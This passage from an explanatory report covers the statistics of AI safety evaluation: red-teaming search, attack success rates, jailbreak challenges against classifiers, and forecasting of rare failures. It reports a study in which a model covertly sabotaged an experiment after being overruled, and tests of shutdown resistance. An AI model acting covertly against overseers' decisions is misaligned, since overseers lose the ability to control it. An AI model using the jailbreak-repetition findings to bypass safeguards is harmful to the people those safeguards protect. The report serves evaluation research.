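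A more direct test could have users with opposite opinions ask the model the same question and count how often its answer follows the user's opinion. People other than the user could also judge the conversations, since the flattery is not aimed at them. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good. The testers' unease was justified this time, but this is a single case, remembered because the update failed. To know how far to trust such warnings, OpenAI would need to count how often its testers felt that an update was slightly off and it later turned out to be fine. Neither post includes that count.

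## What red-team testers' findings measure

Raters judge answers that someone else has collected, while red-team testers search for failures themselves. Testers decide what to try, change their approach when it doesn't work, and stop when they have found something or run out of time. The number of failures they find therefore depends on how they search as well as on the model.

### Red teaming as a search

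Suppose that a model has several types of failure and that each attempt by a tester produces at most one of them, type $i$ with probability $q_i$. After $n$ independent attempts, the expected number of types the tester has found is

$$
\sum_i \left[1-(1-q_i)^n\right].
$$

Suppose model A has 10 types of failure, each with a 1% chance per attempt, and model B has 100 types, each with a 0.05% chance. In 100 attempts, a tester will find about six types in A and five in B on average. In 2,000 attempts, the tester will find all 10 in A and about 63 in B. The models look about equally safe in the short test, but B looks six times worse in the long one. Neither count measures the failure rate, which is 10% of attempts for A and 5% for B in both tests.

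The probabilities $q_i$ also depend on the tester. Practice and better tools raise them, and a tester who speaks only English has a $q_i$ of zero for a weakness that appears only in Khmer. An empty report is therefore weak evidence of safety unless we have reason to think these testers would have found the failure if it existed.

The decision to stop can distort the results too. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and every tester stops at the first success. Some get lucky and report one success in five attempts, while others need 300. If the company averages the testers' individual success rates, the expected result is

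$$
\frac{p}{1-p}\ln\frac{1}{p},
$$

which is 4.7% when $p$ is 1%. The lucky testers pull the average up because their short runs have very high success rates. Dividing all successes by all attempts would give roughly the right answer, but only if the testers who gave up also report how often they tried.

Time limits affect which failures testers look for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six public red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. In exercises with crowdworkers or visitors to a live event, each person spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and they mostly attacked the model where harmful answers were easy to get. Harder areas may have gone untested. If a report lists many offensive jokes and no help with fraud, the model may be good at refusing to help with fraud, or the testers may have found that jokes were a quicker way to finish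 the task.

### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

The full set of attacks was published for only one of the six exercises. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers on early Anthropic models. The models are long obsolete, but the data show how much testers differ from one another.

About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. If the attacks were divided evenly within this group and within the rest, each of the 50 would have made about 620 and everyone else about 28 each. If the results of two attacks by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example of 20 testers, all the attacks together give an estimate of the average success rate only as precise as one from about 760 independent attacks.

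Ganguli and colleagues estimated how good each tester was at getting harmful answers and found that some were particularly effective. Most of the crowdworkers earned a fixed amount per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a single request with a few words changed, which let them produce many attacks with little thought.

These differences matter less for comparisons between models. The researchers assigned testers to models at random, without telling them which model they had. When they adjusted the results for the most prolific testers and for differences in skill, their main conclusions about which models were harder to attack stayed the same. The success rate is harder to interpret. Testers considered themselves successful about 35% of the time, but they saw two answers at every turn, so a four-turn conversation gave them eight answers. If each answer independently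 had a 5% chance of being harmful, 34% of such conversations would contain at least one harmful answer.

People also disagreed about what counted as success. When reviewers reviewed 1,000 of the attacks again, agreement on the five-point scale was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49. One of the main conclusions also depended on how success was judged. Larger models were no harder to attack according to the testers' own ratings, but models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew according to an automated grader's scores.

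The crowdworkers made tens of thousands of attempts but still left gaps. The models had learned from code as well as ordinary text, yet nobody tried to make them write malicious programs. A few Anthropic staff also tried a different idea in informal tests and found a class of successful attack that was missing from the published data.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Companies and researchers often summarise this kind of testing as an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rate means little until we know which quantity it is supposed to estimate. They define that quantity by a distribution of attack goals, a criterion for success, and the conditions under which attackers work, including their resources and information.

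The name is misleading, because the rate is usually the share of goals that attackers achieve, not the share of attacks that succeed. Let $g$ be a goal drawn from the distribution $Q$, and let $p(g)$ be the chance that one attempt at it meets the criterion. If the attacker makes $K$ independent attempts and needs only one success, the attack success rate estimates

$$
\alpha_K=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}\left[1-(1-p(g))^K\right].
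$$

For $K=1$ this is simply the average of $p(g)$. For larger $K$ it can be far higher, although the model has not changed.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 49 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The last column comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack achieved 89% of its goals against one version of Llama 2, Meta's language model, compared with 31% for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the established method was scored on one answer per goal, while the new one was scored on the best of 392. A method with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The new method might still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

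Huang and colleagues varied the settings that control how random the model's answers are, and concluded that some settings made the model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 goals and 49 settings, collecting 49 answers to each goal under each setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 for all except the most random settings, but the share of goals achieved at least once in 49 attempts rose as the answers became more random.

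Both results can be true because randomness spreads the successes over more goals. Suppose that under one setting the model always gives a harmful answer for 20 of the 100 goals and never for the other 80. An attacker achieves 20% of the goals whether they make one attempt at each or 49. Under another setting, the model gives a harmful answer 80% of the time for the first 20 goals and 5% of the time for the rest. A single attempt still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but an attacker who makes 49 attempts at each goal achieves about 94% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar change in their data. As randomness increased, many goals became harder to achieve in one attempt, while others that had been practically impossible became possible but unlikely.

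Repetition may also explain much of the apparent success of more elaborate attacks. A large study by Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per goal and compared them with a single plain request. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the plain request worked for 31% of the goals, the best method for 88%, and most of the others for less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain request 50 times, with the randomness of the model's answers set high, and succeeded on 83%. The two studies did not use identical graders, so small differences between these figures mean little, but a method that does worse than plain repetition has not been shown to add anything.

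The right number of attempts to measure depends on what a company wants to know. If it wants to know how often users will get a dangerous answer when they ask once, $\alpha_1$ is the right measure. If it is worried about a determined person who can try all weekend, $\alpha_{392}$ may be more useful, though even that may be too low. The risk also depends on whether the attacker could recognise the one successful answer among 392. Somebody who wants an insulting poem will know when they have it, but an amateur asking for a chemical procedure may not be able to tell a correct one from a plausible mistake.

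### Harmful prompts that were harmless

A success rate also depends on whether achieving the goals would do any harm. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. When asked plainly and only once, the models they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts, and in a few categories with 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were requests a model could reasonably answer, so the high rates don't necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe. One prompt in the adult content category, for example, asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

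They judged that, of the ten prompts about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. A model that refused only the clear violation would therefore have an attack success rate of 90%. Chu and colleagues had reported a rate of over 80% in this category as a sign that attackers could get around OpenAI's rules.

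Harmless prompts in a red-team test can distort the result. Suppose half the prompts are harmless, and the model answers all of those and 5% of the harmful ones. If every answer counts as a failure, the measured failure rate is 52.5%. Halving the model's real failure rate, from 5% to 2.5%, lowers the measured rate only to 51.25%. The easiest way to get a much better score would be to make the model refuse harmless questions.

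Grader error can shift the rate further, even if all the prompts are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many studies define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. Readers often cannot tell how many attempts an attacker had, so they cannot correct the comparison.

### Estimating what another tester would find

A company that has received 40 reports of failures may want to know whether more testing would turn up anything new. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem during the Second World War, as part of the effort to break the German Enigma ciphers. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes the method that came out of it. If $n$ is the number of findings so far and $f_1$ is the number of types that testers have found exactly once, then

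$$
P(\text{next finding is of a new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.
$$

Suppose the company sorts its 40 findings like this:

| Times found | Types | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 6 | 6 |
| Twice | 3 | 6 |
| Four times | 2 | 8 |
| Ten times | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 13 | 40 |

Six of the 40 findings are of a type that appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new type is 6/40, or 15%. Each of those six would have been new if it had come after the other 39. If the 41st finding comes from the same source as the first 40, it should have about the same chance of being new. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

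Many types of failure can remain unseen even when the chance of finding a new one is low, because the types that remain are the rare ones. Ecologists, who use the same method to study animal species, estimate the smallest plausible number of missing types as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of types seen twice. Here that gives $36/6=6$, so the model probably has at least 19 types of failure, including the 13 already found. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's known works as a sample of his vocabulary and concluded that he probably knew at least 35,000 words that he never used in them.

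*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs to try to expose faults. Here $n$ counts every input, whether or not it exposes anything. In the example above, if the 40 findings had taken 2,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt would reveal a new type of failure would be 6/2,000, or 0.3%.

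*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the approach works even when a test has found no faults. Testers can sort every result by the behaviour it shows, harmful or not. If 30 behaviours have appeared once each in 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt shows a new one is about 0.3%. The chance of a first failure should be no higher, because a first failure would be a new behaviour. For a random sample of the same size, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.03%. Both limits apply only to further attempts of the same kind.

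The Good-Turing formula assumes independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Red teaming usually doesn't meet that condition, for example because testers share methods. Suppose four testers learned from the same guide, which describes five methods, and each method produced one type of failure eight times. No type appears just once, so the estimated chance of finding a new type of failure is zero. This may be right for a fifth tester who has read the guide, but it is no evidence about people who haven't, including many real attackers.

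Böhme's fuzzer also violated the assumption, because it used earlier results to choose later inputs. Over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing six programs, his estimates still had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. A few dozen testers produce much less data to make up for this violation. They also change their methods in ways a fuzzer does not, for example after reading about a new trick.

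The company's rules can instead make the Good-Turing formula overestimate the chance that the next finding is new. If the company pays only for the first report of each type, testers will stop reporting duplicates. Every type will then appear once, and the estimate will be 100%, even if testers have found almost everything. Dividing types too finely has the same effect. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) sorts by shared words, which treats paraphrases of one idea as separate types, so it presents its Good-Turing results as upper bounds.

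One remedy is to set aside all of one tester's findings at a time, instead of a single finding, and count how many of them no other tester found. If most of each person's findings were new in this sense, more people would probably find more. If the testers all found the same things, the company should recruit someone with a different background before concluding that the search is finished. It could also estimate separately how likely each tester is to find something new, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* does for each source of findings, and give more time to the testers with the highest estimates.

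### A private test and a public one

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers first with a private group and then with the public. These filters monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block help with weapons of mass destruction. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a forbidden field.

For the private test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 of them actively took part over two months and spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Sharma and colleagues inferred the hours from usage logs and the participants' own reports, and their average estimate is 4,720, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden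 questions, even at half the detail of an unrestricted model. At roughly full detail, nobody got answers to more than six.

The public challenge in February 2025 had eight questions and drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. If the challenge had ended after five days, it would have had the same result as the private test.

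The two tests cannot isolate the effect of a larger pool because they differed in other ways. The private test used a prototype that refused many more harmless requests, and the two tests had different numbers of questions. In the public challenge, an automated grader also told participants how they were doing, which Anthropic says made their task easier than a real attacker's.

The numbers do show how little an empty result from 183 people can rule out. Suppose the systems had been equally difficult and one person in 339 was able to find a universal jailbreak. The chance that a random group of 183 would include nobody with that ability is

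$$
\left(1-\frac{1}{339}\right)^{183}\approx 58\%.
$$

A team of 25 would have a 93% chance of finding nothing. Anthropic's private group was large for red teaming and included experienced testers, but it would still probably have found nothing.

The success rate in the public challenge also depends on the criterion. It is 1.2% of participants if success means getting the model to answer every question (four people), 0.6% if it means having a universal or nearly universal method (two people), and 0.3% if the method must be clearly universal (one person). Willison (2025) was disappointed that the private test had counted only universal jailbreaks, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic defends the strict criterion by arguing that an amateur would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. That is a good reason to treat universal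 jailbreaks as the most serious outcome, but six detailed answers out of ten would still be worrying if they covered what an attacker didn't already know.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers have so far found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in a newer version of the classifiers, after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Anthropic calculates this as 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, the lowest rate of any version it has tested.

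This rate depends on how the testers worked. They averaged about one attempt every 31 seconds, so many attempts may have been automated or quick variations on others. Doubling the number of attempts without finding anything else would have halved the rate. Hours are probably a better measure of effort, but 1,700 hours is too few to settle the comparison. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the public challenge, testers would still have a 63% chance of finding none in that time.

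The new result could be more impressive than this suggests because of the testers' experience. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), HackerOne, the bug-bounty company through which Anthropic ran the private test, also supported the later test. If some of the same people took part in both, they already had months of practice against a similar system. Counting hours gives their time the same weight as a beginner's.

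### Red teaming as proof that failures exist

Feffer and colleagues are the best-known critics of drawing broad conclusions from red teaming. They found no agreed definition of the practice and no standard for who should do it or what they should report. All six exercises in their review found harmful or otherwise problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The organisers published examples of the behaviour in only half the cases, and often said too little about their fixes for outsiders to judge whether the problems were gone. Feffer and colleagues write that red teaming "verges on security theater" when companies and regulators treat it as an answer to every safety concern.

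Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises that they found through news stories and public reports. These are not a representative sample, and companies may do much more in private. Feffer and colleagues want to keep red teaming, which in every case they studied revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But they want companies to decide in advance what risk is acceptable, and then to report the time and money spent, what the testers found, and what the company did about it.

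Defenders of red teaming can reply that many testers are trying to prove that a failure exists, or to find a kind of failure nobody had thought of, not to measure how common it is. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt much red teaming from their criticism for this reason. The company can study a failure that testers find and try to fix it, even if whoever found it was unusually clever, made 392 attempts or ignored ordinary users.

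This is a good defence of the findings, but it does not apply when testers find nothing. An unsuccessful search proves nothing without some estimate of how likely it was to find a failure if one existed. Companies rely on this defence when testers find something, then often cite the hours of testing as reassurance when they do not. That reassurance is a claim about how often failures occur or how difficult an attack is, so it needs denominators and assumptions that are not needed to show that a failure exists.

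Proof that a failure exists is also of limited use for deciding whether to release a model. If enough skilled people search for long enough, they will probably find some failure in every current model, so finding one doesn't distinguish a model that is ready from one that isn't. The decision has to depend on how bad the failure is, how much effort it took to find, and whether the company can prevent it. OpenAI's comparison with real conversations also showed that hard prompts don't reliably predict whether ordinary users will see more failures or fewer.

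### Frequencies from a search for interesting failures

Some researchers search for a failure first and then measure how often it happens. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, invented situations in which an AI agent might do serious harm, ran them as simulations, and read the transcripts for clear examples. They then ran each chosen scenario 20 times on each model. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and its human colleagues decide to run it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment or otherwise acted covertly against instructions in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in their 200 combined runs.

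The 20 runs are enough to show that Gemini's behaviour was not a one-off. The 95% Wilson interval for the rate of that behaviour in this scenario is 34% to 74%. For a model with no covert actions in 20 runs, the upper bound is still 16%.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these frequencies to rank the models, and not only because of the number of runs. They developed the scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find a version that would make it misbehave.

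Two equally unreliable models can look very different when they are compared on a scenario found by searching only one of them. Suppose each model misbehaves half the time in 2 of 100 possible scenarios and never in the rest, and the two models have different bad scenarios. Researchers who search with the first model will eventually find one of its bad scenarios. If they then run it 20 times on each model, the first will misbehave in about ten runs and the second in none. Had they searched with the second model, the result would have been the opposite. Running the scenario 2,000 times would narrow the confidence intervals for both models, but the comparison would still be misleading.

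Gemini's 55% is what this report calls an elicitation probability, for one scenario that researchers selected because models misbehaved in it. To estimate a failure rate, they would also need records of companies' use of research agents that show how often an agent objects to an experiment, is overruled, and still has enough access to sabotage it.

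## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

If a thousand random conversations contain no failures, evaluators can conclude by the rule of three only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Deployment simulation can estimate lower rates, but it requires generating hundreds of thousands of replies, and it also can only count failures that occur. Counting failures ignores how likely each prompt was to produce one. A model might refuse two prompts in a test even though it would give a harmful answer to one of them a third of the time and to the other once in a billion. Evaluators who can measure that difference can learn about rare failures even from a test that produced none.

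### Measuring how close a model came to failing

The two prompts differ in their elicitation probability. The direct way to measure it is to have the model answer the same prompt many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), using five small open models and 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, none of which used a jailbreak. They first collected one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request.

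| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 look about equally safe with one answer per request, but not with 10,000. The results for 10,000 answers are very sensitive to grading errors, however. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never fails.

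Repeated sampling is also expensive, and 10,000 answers cannot distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a trillion. A cheaper method is to read the model's output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a particular answer $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is

$$
M(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} M(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).
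$$

If the evaluator already has the text of an answer, a single pass through the model gives the probability of each token given the ones before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer. The evaluator can calculate this even if it is $10^{-20}$ and the model never gives that answer in testing. But the calculation covers only one exact wording. Many other answers could do the same harm, so the result is a lower bound on the elicitation probability and may be far below it.

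### A line through the ten worst prompts

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* uses elicitation probabilities from a small test to predict the highest ones among many more prompts. The method has four steps.

First, the evaluator measures the elicitation probability $p$ of each of $m$ test prompts and converts it to a score,

$$
\psi=-\log(-\log p),
$$

with natural logarithms. The score is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million and 0.37 for a probability of one half. Whatever score the evaluator later predicts, converting it back always gives a probability between 0 and 1.

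Second, the evaluator ranks the scores and estimates the survival function $S(\psi)$, the share of all prompts that score above $\psi$. For the $i$-th highest test score, this share is about $i/(m+1)$.

Third, the evaluator fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$
\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b.
$$

The slope $a$ is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Anthropic assumes that elicitation scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which $\log S$ is almost a straight line at high scores.

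Fourth, the evaluator extends the line. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among $n$ prompts. By definition $S(Q(n))=1/n$, so

$$
-\log n=a\,Q(n)+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.
$$

The paper prints $\log n-b$ in the last formula, which does not follow from the line before it and is presumably a slip. If $p_n$ is the elicitation probability that corresponds to $Q(n)$, then

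$$
-\log p_n=e^{-Q(n)}=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.
$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor, $10^{1/a}$, which is less than one.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ above 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ above 0.0001. $-\log p$ therefore falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in rarity, the forecast is as follows.

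| Number of prompts | $-\log p_n$ | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 |

Here $a$ is about −5.7 and $b$ about −19.5. With the sign as printed, the formula would give a probability of 99% at 10,000 prompts instead of 0.2%.

The same line gives the share of prompts whose failure probability is above any threshold. About one prompt in 2.6 million would make the model fail more than 10% of the time. Averaging over all prompts gives a failure rate of about 1.3 per million, so 100,000 prompts answered once each would have a 12% chance of producing at least one failure. If the evaluator had collected one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts and seen no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would have been more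 than 2,000 times this estimate. The forecast is much more precise because it assumes that the line stays straight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments at Anthropic covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts asking for information about it. The researchers then measured the probability that each of four Claude models would reply with one fixed sentence containing a key fact. They split the prompts into test sets (100 to 1,000 prompts) and simulated deployments (10,000 to 90,000). To predict the highest probability in each deployment, they fitted a line to the ten highest test scores, and compared this with a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores.

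When the researchers used results from 900 prompts to make predictions for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for the baseline. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

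Many of these large errors would do no harm in practice, because the probability of one exact sentence was often so small that it hardly matters whether the forecast is $10^{-25}$ or $10^{-30}$. The direction of the errors matters more, because a forecast that is too low could persuade a company to release a dangerous model. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

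The researchers also ran a smaller but more realistic test, in which any answer containing a certain keyword counted as a failure. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and predicted the worst elicitation probability among up to 10,000 prompts. Their predictions were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for the assumption that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. In some cases every test prompt had an elicitation probability below one half, but at least one deployment prompt was above one half. The researchers predicted this 75% of the time.

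Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting a shutdown, and varied the model's standing instructions across 100,000 sets like those a business might write for a chatbot. When none of the tested instructions had made the model prefer the bad option, forecasts of its highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

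In most of these experiments, the deployments were at most 900 times as large as the tests. A company that tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion would have to extrapolate to a deployment a million times as large as its test. Anthropic expects the method to work at larger scales but did not test this because it would have required generating millions or billions of prompts.

The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The experiments met the first condition almost perfectly because one model wrote all the prompts about each substance from a single set of instructions, but real users are much more varied.

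### Why the line can be too high or too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors in these forecasts come from. For the highest score in a deployment, they showed that

$$
\text{forecast}-\text{actual}\approx T+C-G.
$$

The first term, $T$, is chance variation in the scores, and its average is usually positive. The method assumes that one prompt in 1,001 would score above the highest of 1,000 test scores. But the true share varies from test to test and is often much smaller, averaging about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. The error is much smaller for the tenth-highest score. The scores therefore seem to rise faster than they do as the number of prompts grows, and the forecast tends to be too high.

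The curvature term, $C$, appears when the true relationship is not a straight line. The forecast is too high if the rise in scores slows as prompts get rarer, and too low if it speeds up.

$G$ concerns rare kinds of prompt that are missing from the test. In the worked example, suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in a language in which the model's refusals are weak, and each of these prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.5. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the line would still predict a worst probability of 0.017 among 100,000 prompts, although about ten of them would have a probability of 0.5. The true failure rate would be at least 50 per million instead of 1.3 per million, and the test scores would not reveal the problem.

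An earlier version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* describes the usual bias towards high forecasts as favourable to safety. The revised version notes that the bias is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the test. A company that wants a margin can instead add one of a known size to an accurate forecast.

Real prompts gave worse forecasts than Anthropic's synthetic ones. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to predict the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. The eleven models came from two families and answered prompts from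 the same collection, so these are not eleven independent results. They still suggest that the line's tendency to err on the high side may not hold for real users, who send many different kinds of prompt.

Collecting more of the same prompts would help only if the missing kind eventually turned up. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. This training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run, the forecasts became more accurate, but the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

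Schwarzer and Niekum therefore restricted how training could raise risk scores. In the password experiment, the restricted training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On toxic WildChat prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs a set of prompts as large as the simulated deployment, so it is mainly useful to a company that will make many later forecasts from small tests. It could also teach the model to do well on the risk score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training.

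### Sampling from a less safe model

Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and reading it from the output probabilities covers only one wording of an answer. Importance sampling avoids both problems by taking answers from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

Let $M$ be the original model, $q$ the less safe one, and $F(x,y)$ equal to 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is

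$$
p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M}[F(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{M(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,F(x,y)\right],
$$

and evaluators estimate it from $k$ answers by the unsafe model:

$$
\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{M(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,F(x,y_i).
$$

If the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the unsafe model fails 20% of the time, harmful answers are 2,000 times as likely from the unsafe model. Each harmful answer from the unsafe model should therefore count as only 1/2,000 of a failure. About 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model will be harmful, so the estimate is $100/2{,}000/500=0.0001$, which matches the original model's failure rate. A tester sampling directly from the original model would probably find no failures in 500 answers and would need about 1.25 million answers to get an equally precise estimate.

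That calculation assumes that every harmful answer is exactly 2,000 times as likely from the unsafe model. The ratio actually varies enormously between answers, and a few with large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, a much smaller reduction than the calculation predicts.

The researchers built the unsafe model by activation steering. They recorded the original model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the average activations for each set, and added a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model was writing. A large multiple produces more harmful answers, but they may no longer resemble the original model's. To keep the two models close, the researchers could mix the models' next-token probabilities or let the original model take over after the first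 few tokens. They chose the combination of settings using a tenth of the requests.

If half of the original model's harmful answers take a form that the unsafe model almost never produces, the estimate will usually be about half the true value. The formula is still correct on average, because in rare runs one of those answers appears and receives a very large weight, but an evaluator who runs the test once will probably not see one.

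Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and left out requests that produced no failures in those samples. The check therefore covers probabilities down to about one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as the $5\times10^{-12}$ chance that Phi-4 would answer one sexist request, which is too low to confirm by ordinary sampling.

Small changes in wording greatly affected the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Another model rewrote each of 309 requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. An evaluator who tests only one phrasing of each request could easily miss the riskier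 ones.

The researchers then used 30% of the rewritten requests to accurately predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70%. But they divided the rewrites at random, so nearly every original question had versions in both parts. The experiment shows that the method can make predictions for new phrasings of familiar questions, which is easier than making them for new questions. Combining importance sampling with Anthropic's line may be more promising, since importance sampling could supply elicitation probabilities that count every harmful wording instead of one fixed sentence.

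In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri mix the raw next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe version, modified to remove its tendency to refuse. As the original model's share of the mixture rises, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers falls in roughly a straight line. They extend that line to a share of 100% to estimate the original model's rate. For example, if the rate is 1% at a 70% share and 0.1% at an 80% share, they would predict 0.001% for the original model.

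The test used harmful requests to which the model had given no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The method had to predict which of these requests would get at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts. It did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. The test only measured whether the method could separate riskier requests from safer ones, so it is weaker evidence that the predicted rates are correct.

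### Rare inputs instead of rare answers

Researchers can also apply importance sampling to prompts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the general problem low probability estimation. The aim is to estimate the probability that a random input from a precisely specified distribution leads to a particular output, even when random sampling would never find an example.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a very simple case. They fed sequences of randomly chosen tokens to models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in a billion and once in 100,000 inputs. To find the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each of eight input distributions. They allowed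 the estimation methods only about 65,000 runs.

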